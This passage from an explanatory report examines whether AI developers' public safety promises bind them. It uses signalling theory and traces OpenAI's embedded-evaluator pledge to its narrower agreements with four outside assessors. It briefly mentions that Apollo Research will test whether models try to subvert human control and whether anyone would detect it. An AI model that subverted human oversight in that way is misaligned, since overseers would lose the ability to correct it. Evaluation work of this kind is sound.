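| A chief executive's post promising future conduct | Rarely, because the terms are vague and nobody gives anything in exchange | She never meant to keep the promise, or hid an obstacle she knew about |
| A published safety policy | Rarely, as far as the public is concerned | A large developer breaks its own framework in California, or falsely claims to follow it |
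| A safety lead's interview about a model | Almost never, since she is describing a decision | She misstates test results or safeguards while speaking for the company |

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing to make it and faces no penalty for going back on it. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and listener want the same thing. But if a developer gains from being trusted whether or not it deserves trust, a listener learns very little from its words alone.

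The political scientist James Fearon studied a similar problem in a 1997 article, "Signaling Foreign Policy Interests". A government that would fight for an ally wants its rivals to know this, but a bluffing government can make the same promise. Fearon compared two ways a leader can make her promise believable. She ties her hands when she exposes herself to a penalty that she will face only if she backs down, such as the anger of voters who heard the promise. She sinks costs when she spends money now, for example on building a base, whatever she does later.

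Suppose Larkfield and Ostrey could each promise to admit evaluators, and being believed is worth 10 points to either company. Larkfield wants the evaluators' findings, so it gains 5 more points by keeping its promise. Ostrey would lose 14 points by keeping its promise, so it would rather make the promise and then refuse to admit the evaluators.

| Kind of promise | Larkfield promises and keeps it | Ostrey promises and breaks it |
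|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 10 + 5 = 15 | 10 |
| Tied hands, with a penalty of 12 for breaking it | 10 + 5 = 15 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Sunk cost of 12, paid in advance | 10 + 5 − 12 = 3 | 10 − 12 = −2 |

Both companies would make a promise they could break without penalty, so that promise doesn't help anyone tell them apart. Ostrey would make neither of the other two promises. Larkfield, however, can tie its hands by accepting a penalty for breaking its word, and it loses nothing as long as it follows through. Fearon likewise found that leaders usually do better by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely because they can't easily back down. A developer that ties its hands too tightly may be stuck with a promise that no longer makes sense, which was part of Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge to pause.

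A penalty works only if outsiders can recognise a breach. If they have only an even chance of doing so, Ostrey expects to lose 6 points rather than 12, and the false promise is again worth making. The chance would have to exceed 83 per cent (10 ÷ 12) to deter the company. Vague wording lowers that chance, because the company can argue that it did what it said.

### Promises ranked by how hard they are to withdraw

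The forms in the table run from easiest to hardest to withdraw.

| Form | Who can normally withdraw it | What discourages withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Post | The person who wrote it | Embarrassment |
| Company blog | Managers | Embarrassment, and questions from staff and journalists |
| Safety policy | Whoever has the power to amend it | In California, a large developer must publish material changes and its reasons |
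| Contract | Both parties together | The other party can sue |
| Charter | Usually the directors and stockholders, by vote | The votes required, and lawsuits by stockholders |
| Statute | The legislature | Political opposition and a slow procedure |

Rosenbacke and colleagues set out three successive steps: publication, contract and law. They ask developers to take only the first for now because one company can take it alone. Some promises don't fit neatly into any one of these steps. OpenAI made its 20 concessions to California and Delaware in what Not For Private Gain calls the restructuring agreements. It can't simply delete them as it could a blog post, because the two states' attorneys general are the other parties to the agreements.

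The ranking does not measure how much a promise requires. A precise contract can constrain a developer more than a vague statute, and a six-week contract may expire before a policy changes. A charter is also less secure if the founders hold enough votes to amend it.

Companies can also change a promise by repeating it in different words. OpenAI's original promise of computing power named Superalignment and covered computing power secured by July 2023. In 2024, after Leike said that OpenAI had not kept this promise, Altman reaffirmed it, although Superalignment no longer existed. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that he promised at least 20 per cent of the company's computing resources for safety. The new version sounds more generous, but outsiders would find it harder to check because "safety" can cover the work of many teams.

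### From a pledge to four agreements

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These embedded evaluators work inside the company, with its systems and staff, instead of testing a finished model from outside. Later that month, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

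Altman's pledge was hard to define. On 22 September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessments. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, they included time for the company to fix problems before an assessor made them public.

A week later OpenAI made a different promise. Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

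- Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems.
- An internal team to check that those controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board to receive reports and see that the company fixes problems.

The Accord is voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor. Basu (2026) summed up part of the message as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The quoted terms require an outside assessment but not employee-level access, so OpenAI could comply with the Accord without fulfilling Altman's pledge.

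OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* said that the agreements supported the company's commitments under the Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the passage. thezvi notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge and suspects that OpenAI was retreating to the weaker promise.

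The four assessors have different jobs. Apollo will send six people for four months to examine whether models try to subvert human control and whether anyone would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

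The next table compares their terms with what "employee-level" would ordinarily suggest.

| Part of access | What an employee would ordinarily have | What the agreements provide |
|---|---|---|
| Time | As long as the job lasts | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Models and records | Whatever the work requires | A selection; METR's first assessment covers one training run |
| Colleagues | Free conversation | Apollo talks to pre-approved employees and must involve OpenAI before talking to others |
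| Internal messages | The company's Slack channels | None |
| Publication | Nothing without permission | Public reports, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

The assessors have more freedom than an employee only in the last row. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like". This is strong evidence, because Transluce signed the agreement and has no obvious reason to understate the access it obtained.

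OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to the NPR report on HeadTopics. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors have deep access to some of its most sensitive models and tools. Both points are fair. The company has to protect trade secrets and users' data, and giving four organisations full access at once would be risky. But Altman's pledge was not limited to some of what employees see, and the standards did not exist when he made it either.

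The critics object most to OpenAI's control over the terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of its scope. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. According to thezvi, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator.

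Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, gives the best account of what happened to the pledge inside the company. In the week he left, he saw outside assessors negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access. Altman had already promised employee-like access, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" thezvi quotes him as saying that nobody had a good answer. Balesni is in dispute with OpenAI, so his account needs confirmation. If it is accurate, the staff who negotiated the terms either did not treat the chief executive's public promise as an instruction or had received a different instruction in private.

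The agreements still constrain OpenAI in ways that the pledge did not. Transluce will publish which access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the pilot. These terms make a refusal visible, and so more embarrassing. OpenAI also pays for the computing power and equipment that Transluce uses, but this sunk cost is too small for a company of its size to be strong evidence of commitment.

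Transluce's terms also help show who decides about access. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also take a concern directly to the committee, and will send it full, unredacted findings. This gives the committee's directors some evidence that executives did not prepare, though OpenAI staff will still choose much of what Transluce sees.

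By the end of November OpenAI had agreed to a useful first phase, but not to the access Altman had promised, and Transluce's staff were not due to start until early December. The two plan to arrange a longer assessment in early 2027 that would include information on how test results affect release decisions. It will be harder to say that OpenAI has abandoned the pledge if it grants that access, but if the plan lapses, Altman's post will look much more like an empty promise.

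### Employees and directors who speak for themselves

Of the 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, 394 worked at OpenAI, according to Korbak and colleagues. Their signatures are good evidence that concern about the pace of development is common among the company's staff. They don't commit OpenAI to anything, since employees can't set company policy by signing a letter. If a company endorsed the letter through its own channels, the letter's views would become its official position. The company still wouldn't be promising to slow down alone, because the letter describes how hard that would be.

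A single director can't normally bind a company either, because a board acts by voting. When Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, he was careful to say that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and he asked people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". In a footnote he put the risk at roughly 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. These are his own estimates, and it would be wrong to attribute them to OpenAI.

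California's complaint shows how easily a personal statement can be quoted without naming the person who made it. The complaint attributes a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" to "current and former employees of OpenAI". The passage matches a sentence in Christiano's statement word for word. He is a former employee, but he wrote the statement as an incoming director of the Foundation, one of the two organisations California is suing, and presented the warning as his own belief.

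How much a statement reveals about the company also depends on its subject. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he also said Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The probability is a personal forecast, but the remark about the plan concerns the company's present work in his own field. The remark is therefore much better evidence about Anthropic, even if nobody authorised him to make it.

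Courts make a similar distinction. A US federal court will generally admit an employee's statement as evidence against her employer if it concerns her job and was made while she worked there. California's courts, where the state has sued OpenAI, normally also require that the company had authorised her to speak on the subject. Jain's interview about GPT-6.1 Astra would probably meet this stricter test, because OpenAI put her forward to explain the decision. A researcher's informal post probably would not, though lawyers could still call the researcher to testify.

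An investigator can use less formal tests and treat one person's statement as fair evidence of company policy if the speaker's job covers the subject, she describes what the company does rather than what she fears, and the company repeats her words or acts on them. Silence from the company afterwards is weak evidence that it agrees, because it may not want to draw attention to the remark.
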